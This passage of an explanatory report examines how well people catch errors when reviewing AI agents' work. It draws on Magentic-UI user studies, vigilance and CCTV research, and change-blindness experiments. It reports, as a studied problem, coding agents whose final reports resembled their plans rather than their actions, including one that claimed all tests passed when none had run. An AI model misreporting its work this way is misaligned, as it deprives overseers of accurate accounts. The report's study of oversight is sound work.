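The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Participants were most accurate with the specification but took longest with it, perhaps because it separated the answer from the explanation of how the agent reached it. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

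These differences are only suggestive, because participants saw different tasks with each design and some errors may have been easier to spot. The scoring also varied, since "insufficient information" counted as a correct verdict on both wrong answers in the citation design but on only one of the two in each of the others.

Participants took about as long to check an answer as they expected to spend on the task itself. Before each review, they estimated how long the task would take them by hand, and their average estimates were between seven and eight minutes. Reviews averaged about six and a half minutes with the flowchart or citations, and almost nine with the specification. These times include thinking aloud and filling in the answers, so a review in ordinary use would probably be quicker.

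Participants also saw better screenshots than Magentic-UI's users would have. Magentic-UI had taken some screenshots before the page loaded, and had sometimes cited text without scrolling down to it. The researchers replaced these images with their own captures from the websites, so that participants could see the information the agent had used. With the original images, a user might have opened the right screenshot and still been unable to check the agent's claim.

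### When the process looks reasonable

The most common justification for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. Half of the participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A reasonable plan is weak evidence of a correct result, though, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly. In one run that Zhang and colleagues studied, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It opened the right site, applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, but it had searched in Highland Park, a different city. A flowchart reading "search, filter, sort" would have described the run accurately without showing the mistake. This may be why the flowchart did worst when the agent's answer was wrong.

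Looking at the process works better for finding a step the agent skipped. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children. A participant correctly rejected the answer because the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children.

The supporting evidence could also be misleading. Four participants accepted wrong answers because they could see material that supported those answers. Others didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point. One participant observed that an agent's citations lead the reader to the same sources the agent used, which makes it hard to check the answer against other sources.

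An agent's summary can make its process look tidier than it was. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in more than 5,000 sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had actually done. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run.

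The measure of resemblance is coarse because a typical report made only four claims. Coding agents may also summarize their work differently from browser agents. But if Magentic-UI's summaries have the same tendency, a reviewer might approve a sensible process that never took place, a mistake the participant with the pizza order made on a small scale.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

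The third study tested a design that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent's account showed it as met, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the text and the screenshots to the relevant place and highlighted it. Participants could also open the website shown in a screenshot.

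Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared this with Magentic-UI's standard display, without the live view and chat. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. The answers came from GPT-5 runs, and half were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks across participants.

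| | Standard display | New design | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time taken when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
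| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare an effect on time with an effect on confidence. For the time taken to find an error, the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the calculation is:

(229.63 − 270.79) ÷ 61.7 = −0.67

A correction for small samples brings the effect size to −0.65, which in magnitude falls between the conventional thresholds for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). If the times followed a bell curve, a typical reviewer using the new design would be faster than about 74% of reviewers using the standard display.

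The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the time taken to find an error runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. Only the interval for the rise in confidence on wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does. The intervals are also rough, because the calculation treats the reviews in each subset as independent, although the same person could contribute more than one.

The small gain in accuracy came from fewer rejections of right answers. The published averages imply that participants rejected right answers twice with the standard display and never with the new one, and that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. In the terms used for AI judges, false negatives fell from two to zero, while false positives stayed at 11.

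Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to whether an answer was right with the new design. With the standard display, they were much surer when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one (5.05 against 3.64). That difference is useful because someone who feels unsure can look again or do the task themselves. With the new design, the difference disappeared (4.71 against 4.82).

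The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers again prepared the material by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had falsely reported it as met. One participant said a tick made the system seem completely certain. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine went over calculations and similar details, and some then missed an error elsewhere in the run.

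### How far the results apply

Each study had 12 participants, so one or two unusual people could change an average noticeably. All of them worked for the same kind of employer and had experience with agents, which might have made them better than most people at finding errors, or more inclined to trust the technology. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new design. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

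GPT-5 is now an old model. Newer ones, such as the GPT-6 Astra that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, get most desktop tasks right, so a reviewer today would probably see fewer errors but might miss a larger share of them. Half of the answers in the third study were wrong, and laboratory work on attention suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The second and third studies also used only questions whose answers the researchers could mark right or wrong. Someone checking a purchase or an edited file also has to look for unwanted effects, such as a duplicate order, and the studies don't show how well people would do that. The first study was closer to ordinary use because its tasks involved a shopping cart and a saved file. Some people in it changed their minds about what they wanted, for example by adding dishes after seeing the menu.

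### Other reviewers with the same problem

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with an automated system, HANSEL, which uses GPT-5.4 to pick out the pages an agent relied on for its answer. HANSEL then opens them as working web pages, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In tests against human labels, it found 86% of the pages that mattered, and 80% of the pages it picked were relevant.

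Fourteen people, about half of them from computing or engineering, each checked eight answers from an agent. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants judged an answer correctly, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with a chat display that had source links. Both displays included the agent's full list of steps.

HANSEL also raised participants' average confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This test was harder than the one in the Magentic-UI studies because participants had to correct the answer as well as reject it. Some checked that the agent had taken the expected actions without looking closely at whether it had taken them correctly.

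HANSEL's pages are live, so they can show newer data than the agent saw. Browserbase's old replays had the same problem. Live pages make it easier to repair an answer, but they are weaker evidence than saved screenshots.

Programmers also miss agents' errors while feeling confident in the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants resolved only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

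The passing checks probably had an effect similar to the green ticks in Magentic-UI's new design. The tasks involved code instead of screenshots, so the rate of missed defects doesn't apply to computer-use agents. But the larger sample makes the pattern of people missing defects while feeling confident more convincing.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that the time participants spent was a better sign of a successful review than their confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. Participants with more skill in Python also did better, but those with more experience of AI agents didn't, so regular use of an agent may do little to teach people how to check one.

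A visible failure might make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, and when the researchers compared all the tasks before and after a visible failure, they found no improvement.

### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

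Like HANSEL's participants, those in the third Magentic-UI study reviewed finished runs. Someone watching live, by contrast, can stop the agent before it pays for the wrong ticket. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers and treats real-time monitoring and later review as separate kinds of work. It also identifies two kinds of oversight that start earlier, setting limits in advance and planning with the agent.

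Setting a plan in advance seems to help more than watching. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a live web environment, with 48 participants. The methods differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person took part. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but those methods didn't improve people's ability to intervene successfully as strongly once such an action was visible.

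According to Chen and colleagues, people's interventions depended not only on the controls but also on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that called for their judgment. A "Stop" button doesn't help someone who sees the agent choose a non-refundable fare but doesn't realise they may need to step in. Reviewers of finished runs have much the same difficulty when an error is visible but looks like an ordinary step.

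Live supervision does let people correct instructions that they left incomplete. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. Participants stepped in to fix mistakes, to help with awkward menus and to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Someone who asks for toothpaste, for instance, may not realise that the brand matters until the agent picks the wrong one. If they noticed this only in a later review, the agent would already have bought the toothpaste and they would have to return it.

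People differed a lot in how they used this chance. Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back. One group rarely stepped in and let the agent finish most tasks alone. The researchers didn't measure how many errors that group missed, so its members may have been inattentive or may have had little to correct.

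Many users don't want to watch the agent work. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while it ran, largely because it was slow. The participant who caught the residency assumption by watching was also running two other tasks, and could easily have been looking at one of those instead. They could then have returned to that moment in a recording, but they would have had to know there was something to look for.

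These studies don't establish whether people find more errors live or afterwards, because the tasks, agents and measures were all different. A fair test would show the same runs to one group live and to another afterwards, and count the errors each group recognised. It would also count the errors the live group stopped in time, since a reviewer who finds a mistaken payment the next day may not get the money back.

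## CCTV monitoring experiments and lapses of attention

Someone who checks a company's agents every day would see far more sessions and far fewer errors than the participants in the Magentic-UI studies did. Hardly anyone has studied that job, but since the 1940s psychologists have studied radar operators, security staff, airport baggage screeners and other people who watch screens for rare events.

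### Mackworth's clock

The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they tend to detect, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it with British military personnel when the Royal Air Force was worried about radar operators missing submarines. Each person watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps and the person had to respond. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 73% after that.

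The fall therefore came early and was fairly small. In later experiments with simple, stationary signals the pattern was similar, and most of the fall happened within about 35 minutes. According to Noyes, who wrote a history of this research, Mackworth found that people did better with shorter working periods, breaks and feedback, and for a short time with amphetamines.

People find this kind of watching stressful and mentally demanding. Grier (2003) notes that this fits a gradual loss of mental resources better than a loss of alertness.

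### A parcel and a pirate

People can also miss something in plain view because they are paying attention to something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it can happen even when people watch only briefly. In the best-known demonstration, people counted the passes in a short basketball video, and 56% failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) tested this with closed-circuit television (CCTV). The 171 participants were 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored CCTV as part of their duties and 87 university students and staff who had never done so. Each watched one silent colour video of an alleyway and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground.

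Near the end of the video, four people argued, apparently made a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the back of the scene, looked straight at the camera and left. She put down a suspicious parcel in one version and was dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder, in the other. She was visible for nine seconds, and in a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her saw her.

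In a questionnaire afterwards, two-thirds of the participants failed to report her correctly. That included 79% of those who could have seen the pirate and 55% of those who could have seen the woman with the parcel. Some had seen somebody but got the details wrong (one remembered a man with a saxophone). Even when the researchers accepted any mention of a person in the background, 39% had missed her.

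Neither experience nor the length of the video made a significant difference. About 68% missed the woman in the 43-minute version and 65% in the two-minute version. The long version began with 42 minutes in which little happened, so people's attention may have drifted and then recovered when the argument started. Since each person saw only one unexpected event, the experiment also couldn't show how detection changes during a watch.

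### Ninety minutes in a diamond plant

In the South African study *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (Donald, 2011), 42 working CCTV operators and 31 students watched a 90-minute video of a diamond-processing plant. The video mixed real footage with scenes that actors had performed in a plant.

Participants had to report four movements associated with incidents at such plants: picking something up, kicking it, flicking it away with a broom, and grinding it into the sole of a shoe. Each half hour contained six of these movements, each lasting up to two seconds. Donald removed any that a person or machine blocked from the camera's view. He showed participants examples beforehand.

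On average, participants detected half of the 18 targets and made about 12 false alarms, so most of the movements they reported weren't targets. The table divides the operators into specialists, whose jobs involved actively searching the screen for small movements, and generalists, who mostly responded to alarms. The percentages are calculated from the published averages.

| Group | First half hour | Second | Third | Whole video | False alarms per person |
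|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 students | 52% | 35% | 41% | 43% | 6.7 |
| 13 generalists | 58% | 36% | 40% | 44% | 20.8 |
| 29 specialists | 59% | 53% | 69% | 60% | 13.5 |

The students and generalists followed the usual pattern, declining early and then leveling off, while the specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) published these results in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* and discussed the role of work experience, training and motivation.

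The pattern is tentative, partly because Donald separated the specialists from the generalists only after finding no significant decline among the operators as a whole. Everyone saw the clips in the same order, so differences between half hours could partly reflect the clips, although Donald tried to balance their difficulty. Participants could also see the time and may have tried harder near the end. The overall detection rate might also be inflated, because Donald excluded operators who made too many false alarms.

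Performance also varied more than the averages show. One participant caught the first two targets, missed four, caught four and then missed six. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014) examined how such lapses related to performance. The thesis estimates that 23% of participants lost concentration at least once in the first half hour, 62% in the second and 49% in the third. The estimate relies partly on periods when people reported nothing, so it can't establish that inattention caused the misses.

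### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

Companies that sell video-analysis software often warn that people watching screens lose concentration after about 20 minutes. A common source is a 1999 school security guide from the US Office of Justice Programs, which states that after only 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention "has degenerated to well below acceptable levels".

The guide attributes this to experiments that Sandia National Laboratories had run for the US Department of Energy 20 years earlier, in which people watched one or more monitors for several hours a day. It doesn't name a report, give detection rates or the number of participants, or define an acceptable level. A reader therefore can't tell whether people went from catching 95% of events to catching 85% or 20%.

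Some companies also cite Mackworth, but he found a drop of only about 12 percentage points. According to Donald's background reading, performance usually starts to decline after 20 to 35 minutes, but can decline in as little as five minutes under some conditions. Twenty minutes is therefore a reasonable guess at when performance may start to slip. The experiments with CCTV footage don't support it as a general limit, since the 43-minute video made little difference and the diamond-plant specialists did best in their last half hour.

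The guide also argues against live monitoring. It recommends viewing the recording after an incident, which is closer to how most people use an agent's replay.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to Näsholm and colleagues' summary of the results, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

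Two changes in behaviour seem to contribute. When targets are rare, people typically want stronger evidence before reporting one, and they give up sooner on images that seem empty (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They therefore make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections.

Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, and the participants caught many of their own mistakes. A review tool could let people reopen a session they had just approved, but this can't help someone who never opened the screenshot that showed the error.

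People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

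This is a problem for people who review agents, because agents make many kinds of mistakes. A reviewer might become good at spotting wrong dates, which appear every day, but miss the one session in a thousand where the agent changed a customer's delivery address.

### Two bad sessions in 200

As an illustration, suppose a reviewer has to check 200 agent sessions, two of which contain a serious error. Suppose also that the reviewer misses errors at the rates found in the baggage experiment, and that missing one error doesn't affect the chance of missing the other.

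If a reviewer has probability m of missing each of two errors, independently, the reviewer finds both with probability (1 − m)², exactly one with probability 2m(1 − m), and neither with probability m².

| Miss rate borrowed | Finds both | Finds one | Finds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (half of the images had a target) | 86% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 16% (one in ten) | 71% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% (one in a hundred) | 49% | 42% | 9% |

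Two errors in 200 is one in a hundred, so the last row applies. The reviewer has about an even chance of missing at least one error and a 9% chance of missing both. Agent sessions may well be harder to judge than pictures of luggage. In the third Magentic-UI study, people caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers, even though half the answers were wrong. At that rate, the reviewer would have a 29% chance of finding both errors.

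If the reviewer also rejects 2% (an invented figure) of the 198 good sessions, that adds about four false alarms to the 1.4 bad sessions they would find on average. Roughly three out of four rejected sessions would then be fine, and the people who investigate them could stop taking rejections seriously.

A second reviewer who checked everything independently would reduce the chance of missing a given error from 30% to 9%, and raise the chance of finding both errors from 49% to 83%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since errors that one person misses tend to be hard for others to see too. The second review would also increase the total reviewing time from about 13 hours to 26, at the 233 seconds per answer that people averaged with Magentic-UI's standard display.

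Alternatively, an AI judge could select 20 suspicious sessions for the reviewer. If both errors were among them, one session in ten would be bad, and the reviewer would have a 71% chance of finding both, assuming the same 16% miss rate. But if the judge catches each error only 80% of the time, about the share of false success reports that VeriCUA rejected, the chance of finding both falls to about 45%. That is slightly lower than if the reviewer checked all 200 sessions, but it requires a tenth of the human work.

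### How a replay differs from a live camera

Replays share the main difficulty of CCTV, which is that usually nothing goes wrong. But unlike a guard watching a live camera, a reviewer can pause a replay, go back or search the action log. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) similarly contrast searches in which the viewer controls the scene with traditional vigilance tasks, in which the viewer doesn't. They ask whether X-ray screening at airports is really a vigilance task.

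Reviewing an agent replay is probably closer to searching than to keeping watch. The low-prevalence experiments are therefore more relevant than Mackworth's results, since a reviewer who controls the pace can still decide too soon that a session is fine.

Knowing the agent's task also helps. One of Donald's specialists described using suspicious behaviour to work out whom to watch before anything happened. Likewise, a reviewer who knows the agent had to buy a Saturday ticket can go straight to the calendar and the payment page. The same specialists recognised the risk that expecting one movement can make a person overlook another. While checking the date, the reviewer might not notice the agent agreeing to an annual membership, much as people watching the bicycle theft didn't notice the pirate.

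Police who review recorded CCTV have the further advantage of knowing that an event has taken place and having some idea what to look for (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008, *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, a report for the UK Home Office). Someone investigating a complaint about an agent has the same advantage, but someone checking a batch of sessions that all ended with reports of success does not.

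Hillstrom and colleagues found very little research on how well people review recorded footage and relied heavily on studies of similar jobs. They recommend briefing reviewers fully, because wrong expectations make them worse at finding evidence. They also recommend teaching reviewers about change blindness, the failure to notice a change that coincides with a visual disruption.

### Reviewing at one's own pace, and faster

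Reviewing capsule endoscopy recordings resembles watching long agent replays. A patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and a clinician searches the recording for bleeding, tumours and other lesions. The clinician controls the playback, and most of the images show nothing wrong.

*New Generation Express View*, a study of software that shortens these recordings, gives an average reading time of 50–75 minutes. It cites research in which experienced readers detected 20% fewer lesions after their first recording. Being able to pause evidently doesn't prevent fatigue, at least when people have another long video to watch.

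Clinicians often speed up playback to save time, and *New Generation Express View* calls the resulting increase in missed lesions unacceptable. That paper is about another way to save time, so its comparison may not be impartial. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* describes the decline in detection as small but measurable. It still favours about 10 frames a second when the screen shows one image at a time, and slower playback in the upper part of the small bowel, where lesions are easier to miss.

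Agent replays look very different from footage of the bowel, so these findings don't establish a safe playback speed for them. Brief events are still a concern at higher speeds. A warning that stays on the screen for two seconds lasts half a second at four times normal speed, and people in the diamond-plant study missed half of their targets even at normal speed.

However, much of an agent's session consists of waiting while the model reasons. A reviewer would miss little by speeding through those parts when the screen isn't changing, and could slow down for clicks, typing and payments. The action log shows where those actions are, but a page can also change while the agent is waiting, as the Forbes advertisement did.

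### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

Employers often limit how long people watch screens, but there isn't much evidence for any particular schedule. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) collects the available advice. One recommendation is five minutes of rest after 20 minutes of watching. Another is a break of 5–10 minutes after 50–60 minutes, which seems to come from general health guidance for people who work at screens. For inspecting level crossings, under five minutes at a time may be best.

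Schreibers and colleagues also report a suggested maximum of three continuous hours of general surveillance and six hours a day in total. A rota that alternates replays with other work could keep reviewers within such limits. Mackworth's results make this a sensible precaution, but it would not reduce inattentional blindness, which affected people within two minutes.

Reviewers of recordings can choose when to stop, and Hillstrom and colleagues advise letting them, because a badly timed interruption disrupts the work. The end of a session is an obvious place to pause when reviewing agent replays. A 13-hour batch should be spread over several days or several people.

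Another remedy is to plant test targets. Airport X-ray systems insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, and screeners can't tell in advance which threats are real. Donald tried something similar in the diamond-plant video to see if it would keep people alert. One group saw simple shapes, such as a fish or a ball, and another saw photographs of people making the target movements. Twelve images appeared over the 90 minutes, each for four seconds.

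Participants noticed well over 80% of the planted images but were no better at finding the real targets. They averaged 9.3 real targets without planted images, 8.5 with the shapes and 9.3 with the photographs. Among generalists, the photographs seemed to increase false alarms, but only three generalists saw them. Participants got no feedback on what they had missed, so the experiment doesn't rule out planted targets as part of training. Hillstrom and colleagues recommend practice in which people can miss targets and then learn that they did.

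Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how many errors a reviewer misses. A company could add 20 sessions with known errors to the 200 in the example. If the reviewer found 14 of the 20, their estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48–85%. This estimate is imprecise, but the company would have no estimate without the planted errors.

The test would also increase the share of bad sessions from 1% to 10%, so the reviewer might do better during the test than on an ordinary day. Leaving some planted errors in the queue permanently would reduce that problem, but it would add sessions to review. The errors would also have to vary, because a reviewer who sees the same planted mistake every week may learn to look for that one.

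## Change-blindness experiments and screenshot sequences

The people watching the diamond-plant video could at least see each movement happen. Someone paging through an agent's screenshots sees only the page before and after each action, and has to work out what changed. Experiments on change blindness have found that people are bad at this, even when the change is large and they know there is one.

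### The flicker experiments

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, switched back and forth between a colour photograph and an altered copy of it. One object in the scene changed colour, changed position, or appeared and disappeared. Each image stayed on the screen for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds. Each version appeared twice before the switch, so the sequence was:

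A, blank, A, blank, A′, blank, A′, blank, A, …

The picture therefore switched versions every 2 × (240 + 80) = 640 milliseconds. Viewers had up to 60 seconds to press a key when they saw the change, and then had to describe it so that they couldn't succeed by guessing. Ten people took part in each experiment, and all knew what types of change to expect.

The researchers also wanted to know if people find changes faster in the parts of a scene that interest them. They asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly. An object counted as being of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and of marginal interest if none did.

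Viewers needed an average of 7.3 switches (4.7 seconds) to find a central change and 17.1 switches (10.9 seconds) to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered a larger area on average. Some viewers needed more than 80 switches, or about 50 seconds, for a few of the images. When Rensink and colleagues removed the blanks, viewers needed only 1.4 switches (0.9 seconds), whether the change was central or marginal.

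A change normally produces a brief motion signal at one spot, which draws the viewer's attention there. A blank between the two images makes the whole picture change at once, producing signals everywhere that hide the useful one. The viewer then has to search the picture object by object, and tends to start with whatever seems important.

Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Viewers barely improved when each version stayed on the screen for 560 milliseconds without a break, so they hadn't lacked time to take in the picture. They were much faster when told beforehand which object changed, so the changes weren't too faint to see.

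The disruption doesn't have to cover the change. *Change blindness*, a review of this research by Simons and Levin, describes experiments in which patches of dots flashed elsewhere on the picture at the moment of the change. Viewers still found the change difficult to spot, though less so than with blanks. An advertisement loading at the side of a web page might have a similar effect.

### Film cuts and overconfidence

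A cut in a film also replaces the whole picture at once. In *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons used cuts to test whether people notice changes to something they are watching. In their films, an actor began a simple action, such as getting up from a chair, and a different actor finished it after a change of camera angle. According to Simons and Levin's review, 67% of viewers missed the switch, although they could describe the action accurately. Viewers told to look for changes had little trouble.

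Simons and Levin suggest that people remember the gist of a scene and assume the details haven't changed if the gist hasn't. Two screenshots of a checkout page have the same gist even if the customer's order has changed.

Most people expect to notice changes much more often than they do. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, describe an experiment from 2000 in which people predicted 83% success at noticing changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed.

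Beck and colleagues then tested whether people are also overconfident when they know a change is coming. They used photographs of everyday scenes, such as an office or a dinner table, with 4 to 11 objects. After a blank lasting a fifth of a second, the photograph returned with one object replaced by another. One group knew that objects would change. Another was searching for a pair of glasses and learned about the change only afterwards.

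| Share who identified the change | 4 objects | 7 objects | 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for changes | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Looking for glasses | 65% | 41% | 9% |

Overall, 38% of the people looking for glasses identified the change. When other participants saw the changes pointed out with arrows, 83% thought they would have noticed most of the changes without warning. People predicted that they would find 71% of changes if they were looking for them, and those who did look found 78%, so people were not overconfident about deliberate searching.

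A reviewer who opens a replay to see if the agent bought the ticket is in much the same position as the people looking for glasses, and may also trust the impression that nothing else changed. Asking reviewers to look for differences should help, but even the people searching for changes missed half of them when there were more than ten items, and a checkout page can easily have that many.

### Changes on military displays

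The closest research to reviewing software comes from military displays, where operators must notice changes among on-screen symbols while doing other work. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) tested people on a naval display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed at least two attempts to pick the object that had changed. On 15% of trials, they made three wrong choices and were then doing no better than guessing.

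*Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays* (Durlach and Chen, 2003) reports an experiment in which 18 students used a US Army map system with never more than two icons on the map. While simply monitoring the map, the students noticed every icon that appeared or disappeared. They noticed only 53% of changes from one vehicle symbol to a similar one. They noticed about 90% of increases in a small counter of urgent messages, but took nearly eight seconds on average, compared with about 1.5–3.5 seconds for other kinds of change.

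The students also had to do tasks in windows that covered parts of the map. They noticed only about half of the icon changes that happened just as the last of these windows closed. Something similar could happen when an agent closes a pop-up just as a value on the page underneath changes.

Changes are even harder to notice when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when it happened with two others. They noticed all three only 37% of the time.

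### Replaying changes or listing them

Replaying what happened did badly as a remedy when St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested it in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. They had 35 people monitor about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and report important changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude. From time to time, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

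One group had no help afterwards. Another could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed. A third had a table that listed each change in words, with the time and the aircraft's number. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. The figures below are average times to report a change, excluding the time when the screen was blank.

| Help available | Change while watching | Change during an interruption |
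|---|---|---|
| None | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Fast replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Table of changes | 1 second | 10 seconds |

People with the table missed no changes. Those with the replay reported only half of the changes that happened during interruptions, yet they kept using it more than 30 times in each 15-minute session. Another group had red markers on the aircraft that had changed. They missed few changes but made the most errors in reporting them, because a marker showed which aircraft had changed but not how.

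These results probably exaggerate the table's advantage for reviewing agents. St. John and colleagues were developing the table, each group had only about seven people, and the software could identify exactly which changes were important. The replay also took time while live aircraft needed attention, which isn't a problem for someone reviewing a finished session. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people will notice a change just because they can watch it happen.

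### From the laboratory to agent screenshots

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether people notice unannounced changes between an agent's screenshots, so the idea that change blindness affects people watching agent replays is an inference from laboratory work.

The Magentic-UI studies come closest to testing change detection, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured whether people found errors in an agent's work, not whether they saw a difference between two frames. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people used two displays to answer questions about agents' runs. The questions told them what to look for, much as naming the changed object did in the flicker experiments. For *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026), four researchers judged which of two versions of an interface better matched their expectations. They could switch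 quickly between screenshots of the two, but they weren't tested on whether they noticed changes.

The inference is still reasonable. An agent's action can scroll the page, open a new one or redraw part of it, so moving to the next screenshot can replace most of the picture, as a film cut does. The changes in a real session are also harder to sort through than those in the laboratory, because the user wanted most of them.

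Reviewers do have some advantages. They can keep both stills on the screen and often know what the values should be. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) cites research in which American football experts were better than novices at noticing meaningful changes in pictures of the game. Someone who processes orders every day might similarly spot a wrong quantity faster than most people.

### Two checkout screenshots

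Suppose an agent has to buy one museum ticket for $22. In one screenshot of the checkout page, the quantity is 1 and the box beside "Add cancellation insurance ($3)" is empty. The agent sends several actions in a batch. In the next screenshot, the quantity is 2, the box is ticked, and scrolling has moved everything on the page up by 120 pixels. The total has risen from $22 to $47, but it is below the visible area in both screenshots.

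If the digit takes up 10 by 16 pixels and the box 16 by 16, the two changes affect at most 416 pixels. That is about 0.05% of a 1280-by-720 screenshot, while the scroll moves nearly all of it.

A side-by-side view contains everything the reviewer needs, because it shows both quantities and both boxes. But nothing draws their eye to either change, and the matching lines are at different heights, so they would have to compare the page line by line.

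An alternating view shows the two screenshots in turn in the same place. If the page hadn't scrolled, the digit and the tick would flash on and off while everything else stayed still. The flicker experiment without blanks suggests a reviewer would find at least one of them within a second or two. Because the page did scroll, every line jumps at each switch, and this movement hides the two small changes. A blank or a loading symbol between the images could hide them even without the scroll.

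Computed difference highlighting leaves the comparison to software. In its simplest form, the software subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel:

D(x, y) = |S₂(x, y) − S₁(x, y)|

Here S₁ and S₂ are the brightness values in the two screenshots, x is the column, and y is the row, counted from the top. The software highlights every pixel where D is above a small threshold. On a page that hasn't moved, it would highlight only the digit and the box.

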